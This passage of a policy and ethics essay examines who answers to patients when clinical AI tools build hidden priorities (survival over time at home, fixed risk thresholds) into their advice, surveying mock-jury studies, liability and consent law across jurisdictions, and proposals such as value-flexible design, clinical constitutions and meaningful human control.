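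Participants rated the physicians rather than reaching verdicts, and in the newer groups even the worst-rated physician scored above the middle of the scale. The gap in ratings between physicians who accepted standard advice and those who rejected it was much smaller among Americans in 2023 (0.71 points) than in 2020 (1.90 points). It may have shrunk because attitudes changed, or because the researchers used a different company to recruit participants.

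The kidney doctor resembles the worst-rated physician if dialysis is standard care for a woman of 79, because he has then rejected standard advice. If doctors in his town usually look after such patients without dialysis, the program's advice is the unusual option, and jurors may accept either following or rejecting it. Tobia and colleagues note that expert witnesses tell American juries what local or national practice is. A national standard that reflects the first town's priorities could make a doctor in the second look careless for following local practice.

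### The reason that nobody tested

In none of these experiments did the doctor reject the AI's advice because of the patient's values. The radiologist saw no bleeding or cancer, and the chemotherapy studies varied only the advice and the physician's response. We therefore don't know how jurors would judge a doctor who rejected the advice because the patient had told him she would rather be at home. They might readily excuse him. Participants in the newer chemotherapy study had to consider what careful practitioners could have done in similar circumstances, and a patient's stated wish is an important circumstance. But jurors might also suspect that he had invented the reason afterwards, especially if he had written nothing down.

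The experiments still suggest why a cautious doctor might follow the program. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed as well as on how jurors react to harm. To use invented numbers, suppose 10% of patients who go without dialysis die early enough for their families to sue, while 2% of those who start it suffer an injury they could sue over. If jurors blamed the doctor in half of all cases, advising against dialysis would carry a 5% risk of losing in court and recommending it a 1% risk. If the AI had recommended dialysis and jurors blamed the doctor in 75% of cases for rejecting that advice, the 5% risk would rise to 7.5%.

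In this example, most of the difference exists before jurors hear anything about AI. A family can sue over an earlier death, but it is much harder to present unwanted weeks on a ward as an injury. Jurors' trust in the program then increases the difference.

A doctor who can show that the woman understood what dialysis offered and refused it has a strong defence. His defence is weaker if he inferred her wishes from what people in the town generally want, or heard them only from her daughter. The risk of liability gives him a reason to ask her, which is good for her, but also a reason to recommend dialysis instead if the conversation would be long or awkward.

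Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, said in Penn State's account that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the consequences of disagreeing and being wrong are too serious. Patients then endure the anxiety and discomfort of extra scans and tests. For the woman with kidney disease, a defensive decision would mean going on dialysis.

### Where blame goes when software can't be sued

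People also blame the software, which is a problem for courts because software isn't a legal person and can't pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to assign fault for harms involving generative AI. None of the study's four stories was set in a clinic, although one involved a weight-loss plan. Participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself, then divided it again after learning that the AI could not bear any.

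In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, they often shifted part of that blame to the victim or the user instead of the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

In a hospital, the user would be the doctor and the victim the patient. A juror might assign 40% of the fault to the AI, 30% to the hospital, 20% to the doctor and 10% to the patient for not asking more questions. If the AI is excluded and the others keep their relative shares, the hospital has 50%, the doctor 33% and the patient 17%. Many American states reduce compensation by the patient's share of fault, so for a loss of $90,000 she would receive $75,000 instead of $81,000, although nobody's behaviour has changed. In the few states that bar claims by anyone even partly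 at fault, she would receive nothing in either case.

The participants then saw how their percentages would affect compensation, and some learned of rules under which a small change in fault would make a large difference to who paid. They rarely changed their percentages enough to trigger or avoid such a rule. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI jointly liable, so that a victim could collect full compensation from any one of them. This would protect the patient if the software company went bankrupt, but a careless doctor could end up paying the company's share.

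### The United States: the profession's standard

To win an American malpractice case, a patient must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach injured her. Courts traditionally judged breach by medical custom, and some now ask what a reasonable physician would do. Both tests compare the doctor's conduct with the profession's standards, so a doctor who gives standard dialysis to a 79-year-old woman would normally pass either, whatever her preferences, unless he failed to obtain her informed consent.

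The developer may be harder to sue. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A company that had decided how its program weighed survival against time at home might use the same defence, even if no doctor could see the weighting.

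For tools that the FDA doesn't review, a hospital's own checks may be the only ones. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an external test. A hospital may well check more carefully than the law requires, but an ordinary check would measure missed cases and false alarms, not whether patients share the priorities built into the tool.

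In 2026, Colorado passed a law that divides fault between developers and deployers in proportion to their responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues explain that this division applies to claims under the state's anti-discrimination law. A program that puts survival first for every patient would be hard to challenge as discriminatory unless its effects fell mainly on a protected group.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the US, published two frameworks on AI in October 2026. The first covers AI agents that carry out clinical tasks. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it advises clinicians to evaluate a system's "population fit" as well as its safety and performance, and it bases accountability on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, whoever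 set a hidden treatment threshold should be held accountable for it.

"Population fit" is the closest phrase in the American material to a check for norm mismatch. A hospital could take it to mean only that a program should be as accurate for its own patients as for those in the original tests, and never ask what its patients value. The framework also isn't binding.

The second framework, on liability, divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make a customer cover the vendor's lawsuit losses. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to keep AI from harming patients when so much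 of a tool's development and use is outside their control.

In November the AMA went further and adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice (NewsBreak, *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*). Such a law would remove much of the incentive that the mock juries revealed. A doctor could reject dialysis to respect his patient's wishes without fearing that the program's advice would count against him. The AMA also wants vendors to disclose their products' limitations and performance data, but a vendor could publish excellent performance data without mentioning the trade-offs made to achieve that performance.

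The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from moving liability elsewhere. These proposals are mostly about who should pay, and they don't give the woman's daughter a right to find out why the program recommended dialysis.

### England: the liability sink

The Medical Protection Society, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, has an interest similar to the AMA's. In its June paper, quoted by Phillips (2026) in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, the society warns that a clinician could face a negligence claim for rejecting good advice or for following bad advice. Either way, the clinician may become the "liability sink", the easiest person to pursue for damages, despite having little control over the system. The society supports its warning with legal argument rather than a count of cases, but the American experiments make at least the warning about rejecting good advice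 plausible.

Patients may pursue the clinician partly because English product liability law probably doesn't cover the software. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim for injuries caused by defective products without proving that the producer was careless, but courts have held that software on its own isn't a product. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English law applies to new technology, consulted on a statement about AI early in 2026 and planned a final version for July. Phillips reports that the taskforce thinks the Act would apply to AI built into something like a smart fridge. A dialysis program on a hospital computer would fall outside the Act, but the Law Commission plans to review this area of law.

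A patient can still sue for negligence. The taskforce values the flexibility of negligence law, because a court can decide in each case who owed the patient a duty, what standard applied and whether a breach caused the harm. A court could decide that a developer or hospital should have checked whether a tool suited local patients. But no rule establishes this in advance, and the patient would still have to prove that the failure injured her. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, is also planning guidance on AI.

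Equality law may provide a firmer duty to check for bias. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition software without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept some details confidential for commercial reasons, but the court held that this didn't release the police from their own duty.

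An NHS hospital that buys a program with a secret scoring method might face the same difficulty. The hospital would have to consider how the tool affects patients of different religions, ethnic groups and ages, which could reveal some mismatches with patients' norms. But the duty of due regard requires the hospital to consider these effects, not to reach a particular result. The duty also covers only protected characteristics, so it may miss disagreements between patients of the same age, faith and ethnicity, for example about dialysis.

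### The European Union: local data, but whose goals?

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a local check. Developers of high-risk systems must use data that reflect the geographical, contextual and behavioural setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. A developer selling a dialysis program in rural Portugal couldn't assume that data from Stockholm would be adequate. But the rule doesn't cover what the program is designed to achieve, so one trained on data from thousands of Portuguese patients could still be designed only to keep them alive as long as possible.

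Hospitals, like other organisations that use high-risk AI, also have duties. Cognizant lists several, including following the developer's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring its operation and keeping its logs for at least six months. But nobody has to tell the overseers to look for patients whose priorities differ from those built into the program, and the developer's instructions may not mention such patients.

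The EU has also postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act includes a right that resembles answerability. People significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including those for emergency patient triage, can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act, which this right doesn't cover. A patient might therefore be entitled to an explanation of her place in an emergency queue but not of a recommendation to start dialysis.

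The new Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider the specific needs of the people for whom it is intended. But a program that accurately predicts a slightly longer life on dialysis, and recommends it, isn't obviously unsafe.

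The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault and causation in claims involving AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. This was a loss for patients injured by opaque tools. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, identifies proving causation as one of the main legal problems with black-box systems. The directive would have mattered less to the woman on dialysis, because her family knows what caused the weeks on the ward and would struggle mainly to show that they were a legal injury.

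### South Africa and the World Health Organization

South African insurers treat AI as a tool and hold practitioners responsible for any conclusion they sign, according to Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim*. They also expect practitioners' notes to explain why they agreed or disagreed with the software. Such notes would help a clinician who departs from a recommendation for a patient's sake, and would help the patient too if they said "she wants to die at home" rather than "clinical judgement".

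The Health Professions Council of South Africa, which regulates practitioners, addresses patients' priorities most directly in its general guidance on consent. It says practitioners should try to find out about patients' individual needs and priorities, and recognises that beliefs and culture can affect what information a patient needs. A clinician can fulfil this duty and still be unable to discover whether the AI program reflects those priorities, because the duty doesn't bind the company that made it.

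The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health calls on designers, developers and users to keep examining whether a system responds adequately and appropriately in the setting where it is used. "Appropriately" could easily include how the system weighs a longer life against time at home. But the guidance is advisory, so a community that finds a tool inappropriate can't use the guidance to make anyone change or explain the tool.

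None of these texts clearly requires anyone to check that a tool's priorities fit the people it is used on. Several require someone to check the tool's data, its accuracy or its effects on protected groups. A hospital could include priorities in any of those checks, but it would probably break no rule by leaving them out.

### Harm that product liability doesn't count

If the woman's daughter brought a claim under the new EU directive, she would have to show a defect, a harm that the directive recognises and a causal link between them. The directive recognises death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, but not lost time at home. If her mother had developed a serious infection from dialysis, that would be a personal injury, but infection is a known risk of properly performed dialysis, so it wouldn't show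 that the software was defective.

The directive can cover distress and similar losses where national law allows it, but only if they result from one of the recognised harms. A woman who was unhappy on the ward but did not become ill from it has suffered no recognised harm, so the directive does not cover her distress.

Legislators limited these rules to fairly definite kinds of harm because manufacturers are liable under them even if they were careful. Without the limit, a company could owe money to anyone who disagreed with its product's advice. But the limit also means that a program can apply the wrong priorities to thousands of patients without giving any of them a valid product liability claim, as long as it doesn't physically injure them or make them mentally ill.

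A lawsuit might still produce some of the missing explanation. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant presents a plausible case for compensation. The developer's documents might show that the program gave days at home no weight. But the daughter could get those documents only if she had a plausible claim for a recognised harm, so the families most likely to need this explanation are among the least likely to get it this way.

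### How far consent law reaches

The law of informed consent suits the problem better because it is about the patient's choice. The leading British case, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), involved a small woman with diabetes. Her obstetrician didn't tell her about the 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician thought that women who knew about the risk would ask for caesareans, which she didn't think were in their interest. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would.

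The obstetrician had weighed the outcomes for her patient without saying so, much as the dialysis program does. *Montgomery* therefore applies quite directly to the doctor in the second kidney town. He must tell the woman that she can have care without dialysis and, if it matters to her, how much of her time treatment is likely to take. He can do this without knowing how the program reached its recommendation. The AMA's 2026 account of physicians' enduring responsibilities similarly keeps shared decision-making "at the heart of medicine".

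Consent law would be less useful if the doctor never thought of an alternative. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors use professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable, and needn't mention a treatment that a responsible body of doctors would reject. If the profession in the first town regards going without dialysis as giving up, a patient who moved there might never hear of that option. A program that displays only one option could gradually narrow what doctors consider reasonable.

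A rule about what doctors must say before treatment also does little for a patient who never gets treated. Doctors at the distant hospital would need the widow's consent to treat her, but nobody needs it to put her lower in the queue.

A patient who wasn't properly informed may still get little compensation. In *Shaw v Kovac* (2017), an 86-year-old man died after a heart-valve operation without having been properly informed of its risks. The hospital accepted responsibility, but the Court of Appeal refused to award a separate sum for the loss of his right to choose. The woman on dialysis might be compensated for pain or complications from treatment she would have refused, but it would be much harder to claim for the lost time at home, which she cared about most.

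Some American states judge disclosure by what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others by what doctors customarily tell patients. In the second group, a doctor who leaves out how much time dialysis takes may have met the legal standard if his colleagues leave it out too. The law is also unsettled on whether a doctor has to mention that a program ranked the options, or what the program was designed to maximise.

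The norm in consent law is that the patient decides. English law lets patients decline information or ask a relative to help, but their family can't normally make the choice for them while they have the capacity to make it. China's Civil Code requires doctors to explain treatment to the patient, but if that is impossible or inappropriate, they must explain it to close relatives and obtain their consent instead. A doctor who discussed chemotherapy only with a patient's children might therefore have obtained valid consent in Jiangsu, but would not have done so in England if the patient was able to decide.

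## Proposed responses and the part of the gap each one closes

Consent law can require a doctor to ask what a patient wants, but no rule clearly requires anyone to tell the doctor how the software weighed the patient's options. Researchers have proposed changing the tool, the consultation, or who has to answer for the advice. To help close an accountability gap, a proposal has to restore control over the decision, knowledge of its basis, or answerability to the patient. Hardly anyone has tried these proposals with patients.

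### Letting the patient's values into the tool

McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) uses Watson for Oncology to argue for "value-flexible" design, in which a system responds to each patient's goals for treatment. She worries that software with fixed and hidden value judgments will bring back the paternalism that medicine has spent decades leaving behind, with the computer in the doctor's former role. She thinks value-flexible systems could even improve shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose together based on the patient's values.

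In an invented example, treatment A gives a patient 14 months of life, five of them with illness from side effects. Treatment B gives her 10 months, one of them with illness. A program that maximises survival recommends A to everyone. With a flexible program, the patient would first state how many months of life she would give up to avoid a month of illness. If she would give up k months, A is worth 14 − 5k months to her and B is worth 10 − k, so the two are equal when k is 1. A is better for a patient who would give up half a month (11.5 against 9.5), and B is better for one who would give up two months (8 against 4).

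The developer would have to add a way for the clinician to enter, during the consultation, how the patient weighs a longer life against less illness, and would have to do so before selling the program. The clinician would then know what weight the program used and could change it. If the patient's family later asked why she had treatment B, he could tell them that she had preferred a shorter life with less illness.

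Watson only gave advice, but a doctor in Seoul who saw a treatment marked green couldn't tell whether the doctors in New York had already allowed for its side effects. If he then adjusted the advice for his patient's values, he might count the side effects twice.

The case of Alice, from Muralidharan and colleagues, raises a more serious problem because no value of k can express her preference. Her preference for a longer life depends on whether chemotherapy would keep her alive until her granddaughter's birth. A flexible program would also have to show her a survival forecast for each treatment.

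Busy clinics might also use a default value of k instead of asking the patient. A developer could predict k from a patient's age, religion or country, but even a sophisticated machine-learning prediction would be a guess based on other people, and it would often be wrong in a place as divided as the hospital in Jeddah. The program could withhold its ranking of treatments until someone has asked the patient. If she is unconscious and has no family, a guess may be better than nothing, provided the doctor can see that it is a guess.

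*Owning Decisions* (2024) suggests that users need a general picture of a system's values when they adopt it, and sometimes a more specific one for a particular output. Current explanation methods may not provide either. A heat map, for example, shows which part of a scan influenced the result, but not whether that influence was reasonable. A value-flexible program would therefore need to disclose the weights users can't change as well as the ones they can.

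McDougall's proposal is an ethical argument rather than a report on a working system.

### Who sets the threshold

In diagnosis, the choice is often who decides how high a probability must be before acting on it. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes three arrangements that Kathleen Creel and her co-authors considered.

In the first arrangement, which is the usual one, the program recommends follow-up whenever the probability of disease exceeds a fixed threshold. Programmers have often set this threshold, and the doctor sees neither it nor the probability. Stanford HAI gives 80% as an illustrative threshold for cancer. The number looks ordinary, but under the threshold formula explained earlier, it implies that an unnecessary follow-up is four times as bad as a missed cancer, which hardly anyone believes.

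In the second arrangement, the program adjusts the threshold to the patient's attitude to risk. Creel and her co-authors suggest a short survey before the examination, which might ask whether the patient would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour than risk missing a cancer. This gives the patient some control, but leaves out the doctor's judgment. The patient's answers to hypothetical questions may also change once she has a real result.

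In the third arrangement, the doctor sees the probability as well as the recommendation, and decides what to advise using clinical judgment and knowledge of the patient's wishes. Creel and her co-authors prefer this arrangement, as did patients in focus groups at Stanford and Washington University, who didn't want a process that left the doctor out. It gives the doctor knowledge and control, and makes the doctor the obvious person to explain the decision. But doctors may apply their own threshold without noticing, in which case the hidden value judgment has only moved from the software to the doctor, although the patient can at least question the doctor about it.

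The third arrangement takes more of the doctor's time, though perhaps not for every patient. If nearly everyone's threshold for a particular test lies between 10% and 25%, a patient with a 2% or 60% risk will usually get the same advice whatever her values. The doctor can save the longer conversation for patients between those extremes and use the survey answers as a starting point.

For the woman on dialysis, the equivalent would be separate forecasts of survival and of time at home. A probability of disease would not help her, since her diagnosis was never in doubt.

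### Finding time to ask

A good forecast is of little use if nobody asks what the patient makes of it. Macri and Roberts (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, offer clinicians a five-part guide based on existing guides for conversations about serious illness. Before using an AI tool, the clinician considers what patients may want to know about it. The clinician then checks that clinician and patient understand the illness in the same way, asks what matters most to the patient, and reviews all the suitable options, including the use of AI. Finally, they choose the option that best fits the patient's values.

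This would help with knowledge and answerability, because the doctor would learn what the patient wanted and could refer to it later. It wouldn't show him how the program had weighed her options. The guide is also mainly about whether to use AI in a patient's care. Macri and Roberts base their list of values on research into patients' attitudes to AI, so it includes privacy, safety, trust and fairness. They recognise that patients planning for the end of life mention other things, such as independence and dignity. A doctor who kept to the list might learn that the woman with kidney disease was happy for him to use a computer without learning that she wanted to be at home.

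A doctor with ten minutes for each patient may not get through all five parts. Some of the work can be done once for each tool, and Macri and Roberts say that clinicians need to discuss only the values that the patient holds. But a doctor has to ask open questions to find out what those values are. It may be quicker to start with one such question, such as what the patient would least like to give up.

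The guide also assumes that the patient knows what is wrong with her. A doctor couldn't complete the second part honestly with the woman in Addis Ababa whose family had told her that her infected foot was a minor problem. He would first have to find out whether she wanted to know more or preferred to leave it to her family. Macri and Roberts leave trying the guide in practice to future work.

### Writing the values down

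Language models have no single threshold that a doctor could adjust, so *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) proposes starting before the model is trained, with a "clinical constitution" that sets out the values it should follow. The paper comes from researchers at PATH, one of the organisations behind the randomised trial in Nairobi, and mainly concerns chatbots that people use for mental health support. Health professionals and people who have experienced the illnesses concerned would help write the constitution. It would allow a range of clinical approaches and suit the cultures of the people the model serves, but also set a minimum standard of behaviour.

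Some developers already train models with more general constitutions. They have another model judge which of two answers better fits the document, instead of relying only on human raters. Williams and colleagues warn that the judging model may bring its own biases, so a well-written constitution doesn't guarantee good behaviour. They therefore also want developers to measure the effects of training, and to monitor conversations over weeks and months once people are using the product. In Basu's experiments, instructions to consider patients' wishes did little to change GPT-5.2's ratings, which is another reason for caution about relying on written instructions alone.

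Regulators would judge the values, training and monitoring together. Developers of medical products already have to give a plausible biological reason why a product should work. They would also have to argue, with evidence, that their procedures make good behaviour plausible for a particular use and population. Australia's regulator has said that general-purpose AI used for a medical purpose may count as a medical device, so this requirement could apply to products whose developers never meant them for medicine.

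A constitution would mainly help people know which values a model is meant to follow. Williams and colleagues point out that nobody can challenge a value that a developer has never stated. If a kidney program's constitution put survival first, the doctor in the second town could see this and object, and the developer would have a written position to defend. But a patient would gain little control unless the constitution required the model to ask for her wishes and follow them.

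The proposed standard is hard to apply because researchers can't yet measure a model's values as reliably as biologists can measure a drug's effects. Williams and colleagues reply that an ambitious standard would push developers to create the missing methods, just as drug regulation came to rely on sciences that took decades to mature. That may be a good reason to start collecting evidence, but it is a weaker reason for a hospital to trust the result today.

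It will also be difficult to decide whose culture the document should suit. Williams and colleagues would include values such as autonomy over dependency and honest engagement over validation, and they cite British and American professional codes for such values. Some of the families in Jiangsu would object to that minimum standard, while others in the province would welcome it because they would want to know their own diagnosis. A constitution for "Chinese patients" could stereotype both groups, so it would do better to tell the model how to find out what a particular patient wants. Williams and colleagues apply their scheme only to a fictional product called TheraGPT.

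### Taking on responsibility that belongs to nobody

None of these changes guarantees that anyone will answer to the patient when things go wrong. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby address this problem in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* by imagining a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his own classifies it as benign, so he doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. They don't think he is to blame for trusting the system over his own judgment. But they think something is still owed, and that the people involved should agree to take responsibility for it, which they call "shared responsibilization".

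One proposal divides the accountability gap into four parts and assigns each to whoever is closest to it. Developers and their companies would be responsible for anticipating where the tool will fail and for preventing repeat errors. Clinicians and hospitals would be responsible for explaining the recommendation and making amends for harm. For example, a radiologist might tell a patient that he relied on a tool that rarely makes mistakes, that this did her grave harm, and that he is sorry to have failed in his duty to her. The hospital might help with her costs, even if it didn't regard the error as malpractice.

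Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby think people can take on responsibility by declaring it, as someone may settle a dispute by saying "it was my fault" when nobody knows whose fault it was. This would normally be more than duty requires. Here, they argue, anyone who declines does something wrong, though not blameworthy, because everyone involved chose a tool they knew was opaque.

This may seem unfair to the radiologist, who was right to use the better tool and now has to take responsibility for its error, but he shares that burden with the hospital and the developer. He may also worry that his apology will be used against him in court. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby doubt that he would be worse off overall, since a more accurate tool should lead to fewer errors and so fewer claims. That prediction is reasonable for missed tumours, but it doesn't apply to the woman on dialysis, because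 her program made no error.

Her case shows two further weaknesses in the agreement. Doctors would have to explain the recommendation but might not know how the program weighed survival against time at home, which the developer is more likely to know. And a developer that had promised to correct errors might find none, because the program's forecast was right. The agreement would work better for norm mismatch if it also required the developer to explain the weighting and to investigate clashes with patients' priorities as faults.

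The proposal partly restores answerability, because the patient would know whom to approach and would get more than a denial of blame. But it depends on everyone's goodwill. A hospital could rely less on goodwill by writing the duties into the purchase contract for the tool. The paper is theoretical and includes no trial.

### When everyone is responsible

Ferlito, Segers and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare*, share the responsibility still more widely. They discuss the same radiologist from the perspective of Ubuntu, the family of African moral views that Mussie also draws on. They ask how people can care for the victim and stop the same thing from happening again, instead of looking for the nearest person to blame. They call this collective forward-looking responsibility, and it is shared by developers, companies, governments, health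 workers, regulators, patients and the general public.

Developers and hospitals would involve community members, including people from marginalised groups, in designing and introducing a tool. Hearing from patients harmed by a tool might prompt developers and hospitals to prevent similar cases or offer help. Clinicians would tell patients how little they understood of an opaque system, so that patients could decide whether they still wanted clinicians to use it. After an error, the parties would focus on supporting the patient.

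These measures could restore some knowledge and give a community some control over a tool before it arrives. Their effect on answerability is less certain, because when everybody shares a duty, each person can easily leave it to somebody else. Ferlito and colleagues worry more that such a broad duty would be a heavy burden, and they admit that Ubuntu may not avoid this. They still find the broad view useful because it raises questions that a search for one culprit would miss. The woman's daughter would need something more definite, such as the name of a person at the hospital who had to reply to her within a month.

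An emphasis on harmony could also make it harder to object. If a village meeting agrees that old people should stay at home, a woman who wants dialysis may feel that she has no right to ask for it. Ferlito and colleagues reply that Ubuntu recognises individual autonomy within the community and encourages respectful disagreement. They answer worries about confidentiality similarly, and say Ubuntu balances inclusion with efficiency in urgent decisions. These replies describe an ideal but don't show what would protect the woman at the meeting. She would be better protected if she could talk privately with her doctor and the meeting couldn't overrule what they decided. The Ubuntu proposal is also theoretical.

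### Watching the tool and being free to reject it

A more technical way to keep developers involved is to extend their responsibility for safety beyond installation. Developers of safety-critical technology commonly write a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Habli and colleagues argue that writing a safety case only once isn't enough for clinical AI. Patients and treatments change, and clinicians may change how they work because of the tool, so the assumptions in the safety case can stop being true.

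One proposal is to count developers and safety engineers among those morally accountable for harm. It also calls for some agreement, before a tool is introduced, about how much loss of control and understanding is acceptable. After that, data collection on how clinicians and patients use the tool would continue, and the risk assessment would be revised. This gives the people who can change the tool the knowledge they need to do so, and over time restores some control.

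Safety cases were designed to address physical harm, and a kidney program that lengthened lives as predicted might pass every review. But writing a safety case can expose unstated assumptions. Suppose the developer had to write down that 79-year-old patients want the longest possible survival. If 30 of the first 100 patients in the second town then refused dialysis or stopped it early, the hospital would have evidence against that assumption. It would also need to record their reasons.

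*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking a tool throughout its life doesn't help a clinician who is with a patient now. It proposes "meaningful human control", meaning that the clinician must have real authority to decide whether the advice suits this patient. The EU's AI Act already requires that people can override high-risk systems. But a hospital can install software with an override button and still discourage doctors from using it, for example by requiring a written justification only when they disagree with the advice.

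Omeljančiuk and colleagues set five requirements:

- The clinician's judgment takes priority over the tool's output.
- Nobody forces clinicians to follow the tool, and rejecting its advice is as easy as accepting it.
- Clinicians can find out enough about how the tool works to recognise when its advice doesn't fit a patient.
- Patients know when AI has contributed to their care, and what the alternatives are.
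- Clinicians choose which of the available tools to use in each case.

Hospital managers, professional bodies, licensing authorities and individual departments would each implement part of this. The first two requirements restore the clinician's control, and the third restores her knowledge. Together they make her better able to answer for the decision, since it would be unfair to hold her accountable for advice she couldn't refuse.

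A clinician who has the authority to disagree with an AI may still not do so. Omeljančiuk and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians under time pressure may accept an AI's output without examining it. They also cite an estimate that clinicians wrongly accept an AI's confirmation of their own first opinion in 5% to 30% of decisions, and say that explanations from the AI do little to prevent this. They propose changing the working environment because warning people isn't enough. That could help a doctor who has doubts but lacks the time to act on them. It wouldn't help the doctor in the first kidney town, who has no doubts because he shares the program's priorities.

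The fifth requirement conflicts with Macri and Roberts's guide, which would let patient and clinician decide together whether to use AI. Omeljančiuk and colleagues don't think a patient's right to refuse treatment includes a right to restrict the clinician's choice of tools. This dispute is less important for norm mismatch, because the woman with kidney disease has no particular reason to object to a program that forecasts her survival. She needs to be able to reject what it recommends, and both proposals allow that. Omeljančiuk and colleagues haven't tested their requirements and suggest refining them by observing real consultations.

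### Assessing what a tool does to relationships

Mussie agrees that a clinician may have formal authority to override a tool but be unable to use it in practice. He wants responsibility to extend to developers, vendors and institutions, and clinicians to have the training and support they need to use that authority. He also proposes adding a "relational impact assessment" to existing assessments of safety, fairness and privacy. It would examine how a tool affects the relationships through which people give and receive care. The table summarizes the assessment's seven domains and questions, with invented examples of what an assessor might find at the widow's clinic.

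| Domain | Question | Possible warning sign at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Does the tool strengthen or weaken trust between patients and clinicians? | Patients don't know that a program orders the referral list |
| Epistemic agency | Can clinicians interpret, question and override the advice? | Nobody has changed the order of the list in a year |
| Relational autonomy | Does the tool support decisions that respect both the patient's wishes and her relationships? | Staff arrange the trip with her brothers-in-law and never ask her |
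| Local knowledge | Do local expertise and patients' accounts count? | The form has no space for the date a caregiver leaves |
| Responsibility | Do authority and accountability match? | Families complain to the clinic, which can't change the ranking |
| Equity and inclusion | Does the tool burden or exclude some groups more than others? | People who live alone wait longest |
| Moral residue | Does the tool leave obligations unmet even when its advice is defensible? | Staff keep worrying about patients they have postponed |

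Mussie would repeat the assessment after the tool is in use, because trust and dependence develop over time. A hospital could learn things from the results that accuracy tests miss, and the responsibility domain would show when the people who have to explain a decision can't influence it. Mussie doesn't want the assessment to become a checklist or a score. This avoids false precision, but it also makes it easier for a hospital to note every warning sign in the table and change nothing. A hospital could prevent that by deciding in advance which findings would make it suspend the tool.

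An assessment of an imported tool can come too late to affect its goals, so Mussie also calls for co-production, in which local people help design, test and govern tools from the start. Practitioners, patients, caregivers and community representatives would work with developers, health managers and lawyers to decide which outcomes a tool puts first and how much risk is acceptable. This would give local people some control over the weighting and someone nearby who could explain it.

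The people who attend such meetings may not speak for those who are worst off. The widow's brothers-in-law are more likely to join a committee than she is. Mussie wants participants to be chosen partly by who is exposed to the risk, with safeguards against domination and exclusion. He would include religious leaders where religion affects disclosure or end-of-life decisions, and elsewhere perhaps women's organisations or disability groups. This makes it more likely that someone will speak up for widows, but the clinician still has to ask this widow what she wants. Mussie hasn't tested the assessment, and he presents it as a starting point and its domains as illustrations.

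### What the widow could be told

The widow's referral shows how much a change to the tool can achieve. If the program displayed its forecasts as well as its priority list, the clinician would see, using the invented figures from earlier, that waiting three months raises the man's risk of serious decline by 15 percentage points. Waiting raises the widow's risk by 5 points if she can still travel then, but by 30 points if she never reaches the hospital. If her chance of being able to travel later is c, waiting adds 30 − 25c points to her risk, which is more than the man's 15 points whenever c is below 60%.

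The clinician doesn't need an exact figure for c. If he knows her only caregiver is about to leave, he can judge that her chance is well below 60% and send her first. He could then tell her, "You're going now because your risk is higher if you wait. The program didn't account for the chance that you'll have nobody to take you later."

If her chance is 70%, the forecasts favour the man. The clinician could tell her that waiting is slightly more dangerous for him, but couldn't explain why a last chance to see a specialist should count for nothing. Value-flexible design is harder to use here than for a patient choosing her own treatment. The widow can't set the weights herself, because they also determine how long the man waits, so someone has to choose a rule for both of them.

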